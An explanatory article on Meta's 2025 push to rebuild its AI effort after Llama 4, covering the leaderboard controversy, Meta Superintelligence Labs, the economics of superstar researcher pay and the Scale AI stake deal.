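# Meta's 2025 Superintelligence Hiring Spree and Rivalry Between AI Labs Through Talent

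## How Meta fell behind in 2025 and chose to rebuild

In the summer of 2025 Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went after the best artificial intelligence researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with some of the largest pay packages ever reported for technical staff. Its competitors raised pay to keep the people they had. The campaign grew out of a disappointment. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the fourth generation of its language models, to a poor reception. By the end of June Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, had moved its AI research and product teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under an outsider, Alexandr Wang. (Superintelligence is the industry's word for AI that would far outdo people at intellectual work.)

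### Models, compute and the leaders of spring 2025

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, split into words or parts of words called tokens. Each time the model predicts the next token badly, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, to improve the prediction. One full round of this is a training run. It usually has a long stage on raw text and images (pre-training), then a shorter one that teaches the model to follow instructions, converse and work through problems (post-training).

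Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to build, test and run models. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that announced the models, Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens of training data, over twice the amount for Llama 3. It said it pre-trained its largest model on 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations a second, or about 12 billion billion in total. If a company finds out late in such a run that its method was wrong, it has already used the compute.

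Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because the weights are public. Others keep the weights private and offer the model only through a free or paid service. Meta had become known for open-weight models. Its Llama models of 2023 and 2024 were a success, and Fortune (2025) credited them with helping the company recover from its unpopular turn to the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for a shared virtual world.

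A frontier lab is a company that trains models that are among the strongest in existence. In spring 2025 the frontier labs were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the Chinese company DeepSeek close behind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Chatbot Arena, the most closely watched public leaderboard. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were strong at mathematics and coding because they were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute on each question. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

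### What happened with Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025) mentioned an earlier report that Meta had delayed the launch several times because the models missed the company's own technical targets.

The two were Meta's first models to use a mixture-of-experts design. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but each token passes through one shared block of the network and just one of 128 specialised blocks, so only 17 billion parameters process it. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Meta said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of tests and matched DeepSeek's v3 at reasoning and coding. OpenAI and Google had both released stronger models by then, so the comparison made Maverick look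 somewhat more competitive than it was.

The trouble started when the announcement gave Maverick a score of 1417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that one of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so a win against a strong opponent counts for more. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning roughly 64 per cent of the votes.

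Maverick ranked second with a score of 1417, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Meta's post stated, the score came from an "experimental chat version". This variant was tuned for conversation and could not be downloaded. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the ranking. By the end of April, the version Meta had released ranked 35th. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised that ranking with Zuckerberg in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the public version had no such tuning.

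*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of about two million Arena votes, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before the release. An unstated Arena policy let some developers do this and publish only the result they liked. Choosing the best result inflates the score. If 27 equally good variants are rated with some random error, the highest rating will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. Singh and colleagues confirmed the advantage with simulations and with variants they entered themselves. Several of them worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this interest. They also named Google, OpenAI and Amazon among the companies that gained from private testing, though Meta was the most extreme case.

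Zuckerberg argued that the Arena measures the wrong thing. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he called great, was nowhere near the top, and told Patel that optimising for such rankings had "led us astray" from what people valued in Meta's own assistant. He had a point about the Arena, but the complaints about Maverick did not depend on it. Patel also observed that two models in the same class, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, seemed to beat Maverick on many of the major benchmarks. Zuckerberg answered by talking about speed and cost.

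Meta's headline claim about Scout also went beyond what it had shown. It advertised a context window of 10 million tokens, enough to take in several dozen long books at once. But it had trained Scout on stretches of 256,000 tokens and relied on the ability carrying over to longer ones. As evidence, Meta reported that Scout could find a planted fact in a long text and predict the next token across 10 million tokens of code. Neither result shows much about whether Scout could answer a hard question about all that material. By January 2026, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was calling Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", in remarks to the journalist Alex Heath that Finviz reproduced.

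That left Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training in April. Meta had trained Maverick partly to imitate its output. Meta reported that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but the same early version trailed o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zuckerberg told Patel that it would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", conceding that Scout and Maverick were not. Press reports then said that Meta's leaders doubted Behemoth's abilities and had delayed its release. Meta launched its next major language model a year later, and it was a different model from a different team.

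### Two explanations from inside Meta

Bosworth and Zuckerberg have given different explanations of what went wrong. Bosworth told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that a healthy lab has some people improving the current model while others explore quite new methods for later ones. He said Meta put everything it had into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", which left it behind on reasoning and mixture of experts when it came to Llama 4. The record supports his account. Llama 4 was Meta's first attempt at mixture of experts, and in late April 2025 Zuckerberg could say only that a reasoning model would come out "at some point".

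Zuckerberg blames the way he staffed the project. In a September 2026 interview, reported in Chinese in 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he described the period after Llama 4 as the scariest moment, since he had believed that Meta was on course and was unpleasantly surprised to learn otherwise. He had staffed the project the way Meta staffs Instagram's recommendations or its advertising system, with hundreds of people or more working in parallel. That works when a thousand small experiments can each improve the product a little. But he said a language model needs a small group working closely together, because a choice about the data or the design affects everything else in the run. The same month, he told Heath that he had wrongly expected language models to scale like Meta's other machine learning. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* quotes him as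 saying of Llama 4, "we were off the trajectory that we needed to be on".

The two accounts are compatible, since a team of many hundreds with a release to ship is a poor place for long-shot research. Both men attributed the failure to people and how Meta used them, and neither blamed a shortage of chips.

Zuckerberg gave this account after the rebuilding had begun to work, so it may be tidier than the events were. He spoke to Heath days before Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, and Muse had millions of users by the time of the interview that 龙 reported. As recently as 2 July 2026, he was still admitting that Meta's work on AI agents was behind his hopes (Wheatley, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast...*).

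The core of Zuckerberg's reasoning predates the success, because he had explained himself to Heath a year earlier, when the new lab had released nothing. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, from September 2025, he already said that Meta had not been on the right trajectory and spoke of "talent density" and a "group science project". The fright and the comparison with the advertising system came later. In spring 2025 his public tone was quite different. He told Patel that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 models, and when an interviewer at a conference of the payments company Stripe asked how his thinking on AI had changed, his answer in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* began "it's on track". He may have meant the field as a whole, but by then he was privately asking for help.

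### The options Meta had

Meta could have kept its existing team and carried on, which was its published plan in April 2025. Zuckerberg told Patel that a smaller Llama 4 model, a reasoning model and Behemoth were due over the year, much as updates had followed Llama 3. Meta had the chips, the data and a popular line of models. But the team had no new methods in reserve, if Bosworth is right, and experienced people were leaving. Joelle Pineau, the former head of FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, left that spring, though Yann LeCun, the lab's best-known scientist, told Fortune that it was not "dying a slow death".

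Meta could have licensed a rival's model. Apple later did this with Google's Gemini, for about a billion dollars by Kantrowitz's estimate, and Meta itself rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its internal work. Bosworth argues against relying on rivals because a company with a competitive model of its own can always fall back on it, which limits what a supplier can charge. This is a good reason to have a decent model but a weaker reason to have the best one, especially since Bosworth also expects that consumers will soon not care which model they are using. Zuckerberg also argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta wants models trained from the start for personal assistants, with a strong grasp of images and video, while other companies have different aims.

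Zuckerberg could also have slowed down, but he openly rejected that option. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side", meaning the risk of arriving late (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). The same month he told Heath that an AI bubble was "quite possible".

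By that argument, spending is worthwhile when the chance that powerful AI comes early is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*), where *W* is the money wasted if it comes late and *L* is Meta's loss if it comes early and Meta has missed it. If *W* is $200 billion and *L* is, say, $1 trillion, the chance need only exceed one in six. But this assumes that the spending works. If it has an even chance of closing the gap, the threshold doubles to one in three, and Meta had more reason than most companies to doubt its chances because its last model had gone wrong. The case for spending therefore depended heavily on whether Meta could change what had failed, which both executives said was the team.

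Bosworth's description of the mood suggests that Meta never came close to leaving the AI race. He told Kantrowitz that Zuckerberg stopped treating AI as one bet among many, began to treat it as the foundation of the whole company, and "went founder mode".

Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, retells the account of Meta's rebuilding that Zuckerberg and Wang gave on Cheeky Pint in October 2026. In April 2025, shortly after Llama 4's lukewarm reception, Zuckerberg began calling people for advice, including Wang, co-founder of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His main point was talent density, meaning that a lab does not need many people, but those it has must be exceptionally good. He also stressed being ready to start again from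 scratch. Zuckerberg concluded that he needed somebody who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and he chose Wang, whom he brought in by buying a large stake in Scale AI.

Wang turned out to have a personal stake in his advice, but it fitted what Zuckerberg had come to believe about Llama 4. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained, promising to do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". By September TBD Lab, the group that was to build the next models, sat beside his desk behind a restricted door. Heath, who walked through, saw a couple of dozen researchers there. Zuckerberg wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads. He told Heath that few people could do this, which made "each seat on that boat" precious. He also claimed that Meta now had far more compute per researcher than any other lab.

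### Timeline, April 2025 to December 2026

- 5 April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and previews Behemoth.
- April 2025: Zuckerberg calls Wang for advice, and Wang replies with a memo.
- June 2025: Meta agrees to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Wang joins Meta.
- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- August 2025: Meta divides MSL into four groups, one of them TBD Lab.
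- October 2025: Meta cuts about 600 jobs in MSL.
- November 2025: LeCun leaves to found his own company.
- January 2026: Meta's staff get access to the rebuilt team's first model.
- 8 April 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark, MSL's first public model, with closed weights.
- 2 July 2026: News breaks that Zuckerberg finds the work on AI agents slower than he had hoped.
- 9 July 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1.
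- 10 August 2026: Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model.
- 8 September 2026: Meta launches the Muse agent in the United States.
- 12 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Wonder, MSL's first model that the company calls frontier-class.
- November 2026: Wang warns publicly that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction.
- December 2026: Wang still leads MSL.

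## Why a lab would pay so much for one researcher

Zuckerberg called each seat in his new lab precious because few people could hold a whole language model project in their heads. He was describing the kind of labour market that the economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981. In most occupations pay rises roughly in step with ability, but in a few, a very small advantage in ability at the top brings an enormous difference in income.

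*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies Rosen's reasoning to the people who build language models. It estimates that postdoctoral researchers earn around $50,000 a year, most frontier-lab researchers about $1 million, and superstars over $30 million. The superstar figure is rough because it comes from news reports.

### A small edge and a large market

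Rosen's superstar effect appears only when one person's work reaches a very large market and a greater quantity of lesser work is a poor substitute for it. A plumber mends one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns slightly more. A singer's recording can reach every listener at once, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* includes Rosen's point that several mediocre singers do not add up to a great one. Few listeners would say Taylor Swift sings several times better than other extremely popular singers such as Ed Sheeran, but Epoch AI estimates that she earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, while they each earned $5 million to $25 million.

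A frontier lab has a large market. Almost a billion people use OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the same few models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user. An improvement worth one dollar a year to each of them would be worth about a billion dollars a year in total.

It is less obvious that one star is worth more to Meta than the many good researchers it could hire for the same price. Epoch AI's explanation is that labs do not have enough compute to test every idea. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten researchers cited limited compute when they predicted that labs would keep their best research tools to themselves, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One of them estimated that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

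In an example from Epoch AI, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar draws useful insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they all find the same two insights and miss the third.

The example assumes that the very good researchers all understand the same experiments. If each instead understood a random two of the ten, the chance that two researchers would both miss a given experiment would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Together they would understand 3.6 experiments on average, more than the star. The argument therefore works only if there are results that good researchers miss no matter how many of them look. People in the labs plainly believe this about research taste, the knack of knowing which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to measure research taste.

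Small differences in skill can also lead to large differences in pay because of the resources a researcher controls. Autor (2026) argues in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that wages need not be proportional to skill when a worker's output depends on the capital that comes with the job. Suppose a lab puts one person in charge of $1 billion of compute, and that person wastes 5 per cent less of it than the next-best candidate would. Hiring the better candidate is worth an extra $50 million to the lab, although the two are nearly equal in skill. If Zuckerberg was right about Meta's lead in compute per researcher, the same skill was worth more there.

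A researcher who earns a hundred times as much as another need not be a hundred times better. Older studies listed in MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* estimate that the top 1 per cent of inventors are five to ten times as productive as the average inventor, and that star programmers are eight times as productive as the average programmer. But Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* calls the engineer with ten times the impact of others a legend as old as the software industry, and argues that teams do the most consequential scientific work. Rosen's effect does not require a tenfold gap, so the pay could make sense even if such engineers don't exist.

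Another explanation is that employers bid for famous names because they have tried too few unknown ones. In a model by Tervio (2009), firms bid too much for workers with a track record and give too few novices a chance, which raises the pay of proven workers even though others just as good may exist. The problem is worst when nobody can tell in advance who is good and when the job ties up expensive resources. Leading a large training run is such a job, and a company would hesitate to give it to someone who had never done it. If this explanation is right, pay is high partly because few people have had the chance to prove themselves, and a lab could lower it by giving more of its own staff that chance.

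### What a slightly better chance of winning is worth

These forces would raise pay even if the labs sold ordinary software. Epoch AI argues that pay rises further because the labs are racing to automate huge parts of human work, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner.

Suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion to a lab, and that one recruit raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to 10.05 per cent. The expected gain is 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $500 million. Both inputs are hypothetical, but the calculation shows how a chief executive who believes in a prize of that size can justify almost any salary. The reasoning is nearly impossible to check because nobody can observe a change of 0.05 percentage points in a lab's chances, so it would justify a useless hire as easily as a good one.

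The trillion-dollar figure depends on one lab taking most of the value. If several labs end up with comparable models and customers switch between them freely, as Bosworth expects consumers to do, coming first is worth much less.

A researcher's value to a lab also depends on how far behind the lab is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the commercial prize as a logit contest, in which reaching a capability before rivals raises a lab's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A small step forward raises that chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the lab's current chance. That product is 0.25 for a lab with even odds and 0.0475 for a lab with a 5 per cent chance, so the lab far behind gains about a fifth as much from the same step. This is one reason laggards drop out in some race models.

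Most of the value of such a hire goes to the lab rather than to society. A lab that raises its own chance of winning lowers its rivals' chances, and the world may get the same technology at about the same time either way. Epoch AI compares the labs with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no social benefit.

### What a recruit brings

A lab is paying partly for what a researcher learned at the old employer's expense. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have never run. Knowing what failed is as useful as knowing what worked, because the lab can use its compute on something else. Bosworth's account of Llama 4 suggests that Meta lacked much of this knowledge. Trade-secret law forbids recruits to hand over confidential material, but they still remember which ideas failed.

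Labs can get less and less of this knowledge without hiring the people who have it. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI researchers who left American universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Those who went to industry published about 65 per cent fewer papers a year. They filed far more successful patent applications, but a patent discloses only what the company chooses to protect that way.

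Research on noncompetes, contract terms that bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time, also provides evidence that knowledge moves with people. In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) used changes in how far American states enforce these terms and found that noncompetes reduce innovation, especially for the most novel patents. A shortage of new firms did not explain the whole effect, and they attribute the rest to slower movement of knowledge between companies.

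A recruit may also bring colleagues. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a firm in which the departure of someone hard to replace worsens the firm's prospects, which gives the next person a reason to leave, as in a bank run. The first hire from a team is then worth more to the challenger than that person's own work, and the current employer loses more than that work. Hoffmann and Vladimirov find that firms can limit the danger with pay that grows for those who stay when others leave, such as a shared bonus pool or shares that vest (become the employee's own over time).

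### Hiring to keep someone from a rival

The reasons so far concern what the recruit does in the new job, but a company might also hire somebody mainly so that a competitor cannot. The amount the company would pay if the researcher were otherwise going to retire is the value of employing the researcher, and anything it pays beyond that is the value of denying the researcher to a rival.

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, work out when denial pays. An established firm chooses a wage *w* and hires *n* researchers, and its expected profit is

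*φnγπ* + (1 − *φn* − *f*(*w*))*π* − *nw*.

Here *π* is the firm's present profit, *φ* is the chance that one researcher produces an innovation, and *γ* is the factor by which an innovation multiplies profit. The function *f*(*w*) is the chance that a newcomer innovates first and takes the whole market. A higher wage raises the wage bill *nw* but also lowers *f*(*w*), because only newcomers with unusually good prospects can afford researchers at that price. The established firm may therefore choose to pay above the competitive wage.

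This works only if high wages do not bring in many more researchers. Using American patent applications from 1970 to 2019, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that when the average market value of patents in a field rises by 1 per cent, the number of inventors applying for patents there rises by only 0.14 per cent. For 1996 to 2019 alone, the figure was 0.07 per cent. If AI is similar, a bidding war in the short run mostly raises the pay of people already in the field.

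The model only partly fits the AI labs. Denial dominates when innovations are small, newcomers are inefficient at research and entry is expensive. Entry into frontier AI is expensive, but the field's recent innovations have not been small. Meta was also the challenger in 2025 and had no lead in language models to defend.

*Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models how a company may hire a start-up's staff to keep them from a competitor, even when the hire would lose money on its own. The model predicts volatile hiring and firing, since these employees are easy to let go later. *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?*, by Akcigit and Goldschlag, models an extreme case in which an established firm offers an inventor more than a start-up would and then leaves the inventor's idea unused.

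It is hard to prove that a firm is hoarding talent. Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown looked for evidence among software companies whose patent protection the US Supreme Court had weakened. They found that the affected firms kept more of their skilled employees afterwards. Wu and Qian interpret this as talent hoarding, in which large firms keep researchers "on the bench" so that challengers cannot hire them. They recommend limits on garden leave, the practice of paying departing staff to wait before joining a rival.

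The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre, objected in Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* that the data show only that the firms kept more skilled people. The idle researchers, shut-out rivals and lost innovation come from the model's assumptions, which exclude the possibility that keeping the staff was simply good management. The objection is strong, because a company that can no longer patent its software has to protect its know-how in other ways, most obviously by keeping the people who have it, and it would give them plenty to do. To tell the explanations apart, a study would have to show what the retained employees worked on.

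A company that hires an AI start-up's team can gain staff and remove a rival at the same time. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that a frontier start-up's ability to compete lies almost entirely in its team, so a large company that hires the team has absorbed a competitor. Hiring a researcher from OpenAI or Google doesn't have the same effect, because those companies have thousands of other staff. Meta also gave every sign of wanting to use its recruits. Keeping researchers from rivals was probably at most a side benefit for Meta, but it would have been a real consideration for the labs that stood to lose people.

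### How the bidding sets the price

Suppose a researcher is worth $200 million to a rival lab over the length of a contract and $150 million to the current employer. The employer will match offers up to $150 million, so the researcher moves for just over that amount and the rival gains almost $50 million. If the values are reversed, the researcher stays, because the employer can beat any offer that makes sense for the rival. But the failed bid can still push the researcher's pay up to $150 million.

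The second-highest bidder sets a researcher's pay. If the only other interested company would pay 60, the employer has to pay about 60. If a newcomer is willing to pay 150, the employer has to pay about 150. A rich newcomer can therefore raise pay across an industry without hiring many people, even if nobody's ability has changed.

A lab will also pay more to keep a researcher from a rival. Suppose that each of two labs would gain 100 from the researcher's work and lose 50 if the researcher worked for the other. Each will then bid up to 150. The winner pays 150 for work worth 100, so both labs end up losing 50, and the researcher gets the extra 50 in pay. Both labs would have preferred to avoid the bidding war. High-frequency traders face a similar problem.

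A challenger might value a researcher more than the current employer does because the employer already has the results of the researcher's past experiments, which are new to the challenger. The employer may also have several equally good researchers. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of each additional researcher at a given level falls exponentially, so a lab with no stars gains much more by hiring one than a lab with ten loses when one leaves. An employer that matches one offer may also have to raise pay for many other staff, which lowers what it can sensibly bid for any one of them.

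A researcher's current employer has the advantage of knowing the researcher better than rivals do. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023), a study of computer scientists with doctorates, starts from this problem. Conference papers give outside employers some public evidence of a person's research, but when the work is secret, the current employer can exploit what only it knows. A rival therefore risks overpaying for the people it manages to hire. If an employer that has watched a researcher for five years declines to match an offer of 150, one possible reason is that the researcher is not worth 150. This risk grows as labs publish less.

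Competition of this sort gives workers an unusually large share of what they produce. The researcher in the example gets three-quarters of the 200. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) estimated the share at ordinary innovative firms from how pay changed when firms won patents. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar, and those who had been there since the year of the patent application received roughly twice that. Kline and colleagues think the money goes to senior staff because they cost the most to replace.

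### What top researchers earned before 2025

Offers reported in the press are a poor guide to what people earn. For better evidence, Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to the US Census Bureau's files on jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. In 2015 dollars, the annual earnings needed to be in the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities. The gap between the two grew about fivefold, compared with 75 per cent among scientists in general.

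The rise was concentrated at the top, as Rosen's theory would predict for a growing market. Men's average earnings in industry rose by about a third, from $120,000 in the first decade to $158,000 in the second, while the top threshold more than tripled over the whole period. The threshold began to climb steeply in the early 2010s, around the time AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, showed what neural networks could do with large datasets and powerful chips. The timing fits the idea that compute makes the best researchers more valuable, though it could also be explained simply by rising demand for a scarce skill.

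These figures understate earnings at the very top. The records include vested shares and exercised options, but they leave out unexercised options and capital gains, and they stop in 2021. Epoch AI's superstars, at over $30 million a year, would earn more than fifteen times the 2021 threshold, before adjusting for inflation.

### Whether stars keep performing after a move

Meta pays these sums on the assumption that a researcher who was brilliant at OpenAI will be brilliant at Meta. The best-known test of that assumption is *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), which studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted as stars the analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in an industry, based on votes by the money managers who use their research. Analysts seemed likely to perform as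 well after changing banks, because most worked in the New York area and those who moved usually went on covering the same companies for the same clients.

Even so, 46 per cent of the stars did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its share price dropped by an average of 0.74 per cent, which cost investors about $24 million. Of the stars, 36 per cent left within three years and another 29 per cent in the two years after that. AI researchers seem no more settled. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), labs are finding it almost as hard to keep elite researchers as to hire them.

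How much an analyst's performance fell depended on which banks they moved between, which matters for Meta. Analysts who moved between banks with similar resources recovered after two years. Performance fell most among those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one, while those who moved from a smaller bank to a bigger one often had no fall. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper on star analysts, likewise found no significant decline among those who joined a more capable firm or moved with colleagues. It also found that a bank's share price fell most when it hired from a more capable competitor.

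A researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta got more compute, if Zuckerberg was right about compute per researcher, but joined a lab that had clearly had less recent success with language models. The analyst studies can't show which of these matters more, though they suggest that Meta was wiser to hire groups who had worked together than to hire individuals separately.

There are reasons to discount these results. The rankings are votes, and money managers may vote for a bank's sales force and reputation as well as for the analyst. Stars may also be more likely to move when they expect their performance to decline. But one former Merrill Lynch star's experience supports the effect. The star told Groysberg and colleagues that getting information from a company took three days at the smaller bank, while an assistant at Merrill would have obtained it in less than an hour.

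If a 20 per cent fall in performance reduced value by the same proportion, the researcher's value to the challenger would drop from 200 to 160, still enough to cover a payment of 150. But the superstar effect means a small drop in performance can cause a much larger drop in value. In Epoch AI's example, the whole premium comes from one extra insight in ten experiments. A star who understands three in ten experiments at the old lab but only two at the new one performs like a very good researcher and no longer justifies the premium.

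How much a move hurts a star's performance depends on the job. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes a study of American football in which wide receivers, who depend on elaborate plans with their teammates, did worse after changing teams, while punters, who mostly kick the ball, did not. AI researchers are more like the receivers if Zuckerberg is right that language model teams have to work closely together. Groysberg describes another exception in IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?*, writing that star women often keep performing well after a move because they rely less on a company's internal networks and choose their next employer more carefully.

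Scientists may keep more of their performance than stock analysts do when they change employers. *The role of human capital* (Liu, Mao and Tian, 2023) found that inventors matter six to eight times as much as their firms for the number of patents and citations. By contrast, a study of mutual funds cited by Groysberg and colleagues attributed 30 per cent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 per cent to the institution. AI research looks more like invention than fund management, though a frontier model needs far more shared equipment and code than most patents do.

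Hiring a star also affects existing staff. The Economist reports that Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro found that existing analysts, especially lower-ranked ones, performed worse after a star arrived. In British law firms between 2000 and 2017, practice areas that hired a star did worse the following year than those that did not. But Rebecca Kehoe and Daniel Tzabbar found that collaborative stars in American biotech firms made their colleagues more productive. An analysis of Wall Street rankings from 1996 to 2001, summarised by strategy+business, found that stars improved a research team up to a point, after which adding more made it less effective. The Economist thinks star hires may work out better in AI than in finance, because the newest knowledge is so valuable and a new lab has fewer existing staff to upset.

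The closest evidence on AI itself concerns ordinary staff. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) searched 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI skills and tracked about 1.2 million AI workers as they changed employers. They then tested whether 3,502 public companies sold more, with the same materials, capital and labour, when they had hired AI workers from firms where such workers made up a large share of staff. The hires came from almost 16,000 firms.

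Wang and colleagues estimate the gain at about 0.5 per cent of output. Earlier studies found 2 to 3 per cent for information technology workers in general, but those workers were about 2 per cent of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2 per cent. Adjusting for that difference, they judge the AI effect to be two to three times as large. The gain came from hiring people from firms that had flat hierarchies and experimented rapidly, while hires from other firms brought little or nothing. When Wang and colleagues tested both traits together, only flat hierarchy still mattered.

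Better companies may simply hire better people, so the study also used differences between states in the enforcement of noncompetes, which affect who can move but should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The results were in the same direction. The study's measure of flatness is questionable, though, because it divides a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which is capped at twelve, so a very large company will nearly always count as flat. The finding may partly mean that companies benefit from hiring people from big companies. Either reading is encouraging for Meta, since Google is enormous and the newer labs rely on constant experiments, but the sample covers public companies and typical AI employees, whose pay was far below the sums offered in 2025.

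## What Meta offered, and who accepted

Wang was Meta's most expensive recruit. To get him, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, in a deal it announced on 12 June 2025. Wang says in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) that the deal took five or six weeks.

This is hiring by investment, in which a company buys a stake in a start-up, or a licence from it, and hires its leaders without buying the whole firm. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) compares the Scale deal with two from 2024. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the chatbot company Inflection AI, along with some colleagues, and Inflection continued as a smaller company. Google did much the same with Character.AI, another chatbot company. The start-ups' investors were paid in both deals, which is why they accepted losing the people they had backed. Scale's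 investors and employees also received part of Meta's payment.

Reports of the price differ slightly. The Standard's *Meta to pay nearly US15 billion for Scale AI stake* credits the early figure to The Information. Axios put the final price at around $15 billion in cash, and the $14.3 billion figure came with the announcement. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), finance chief Susan Li said that the company had invested $15.1 billion in unlisted companies that quarter, including the Scale stake. That total is the nearest thing to a figure for the deal in Meta's accounts.

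Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, which valued the whole company at about $29 billion. Investors had valued it at $13.8 billion a year earlier, when the same stake would have cost about $6.8 billion. The $7.5 billion difference is a rough estimate of what Meta paid for Wang and for speed, but it is too high if Scale had become more valuable in the meantime. Scale thought it had, because it expected its revenue to rise from $870 million in 2024 to more than $2 billion in 2025. Only about ten of its roughly 1,500 employees went to Meta with Wang, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

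### Why Meta took a minority stake without votes

A company that buys control of another large company in the United States normally has to notify the antitrust authorities and wait. Meta's stake was below half and carried no votes, so the deal did not require a review, according to Godoy's *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*. Meta was already defending its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp in court, and a long review would have kept Wang away for months. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, called the structure smart in Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) pointed out that regulators could still investigate the deal.

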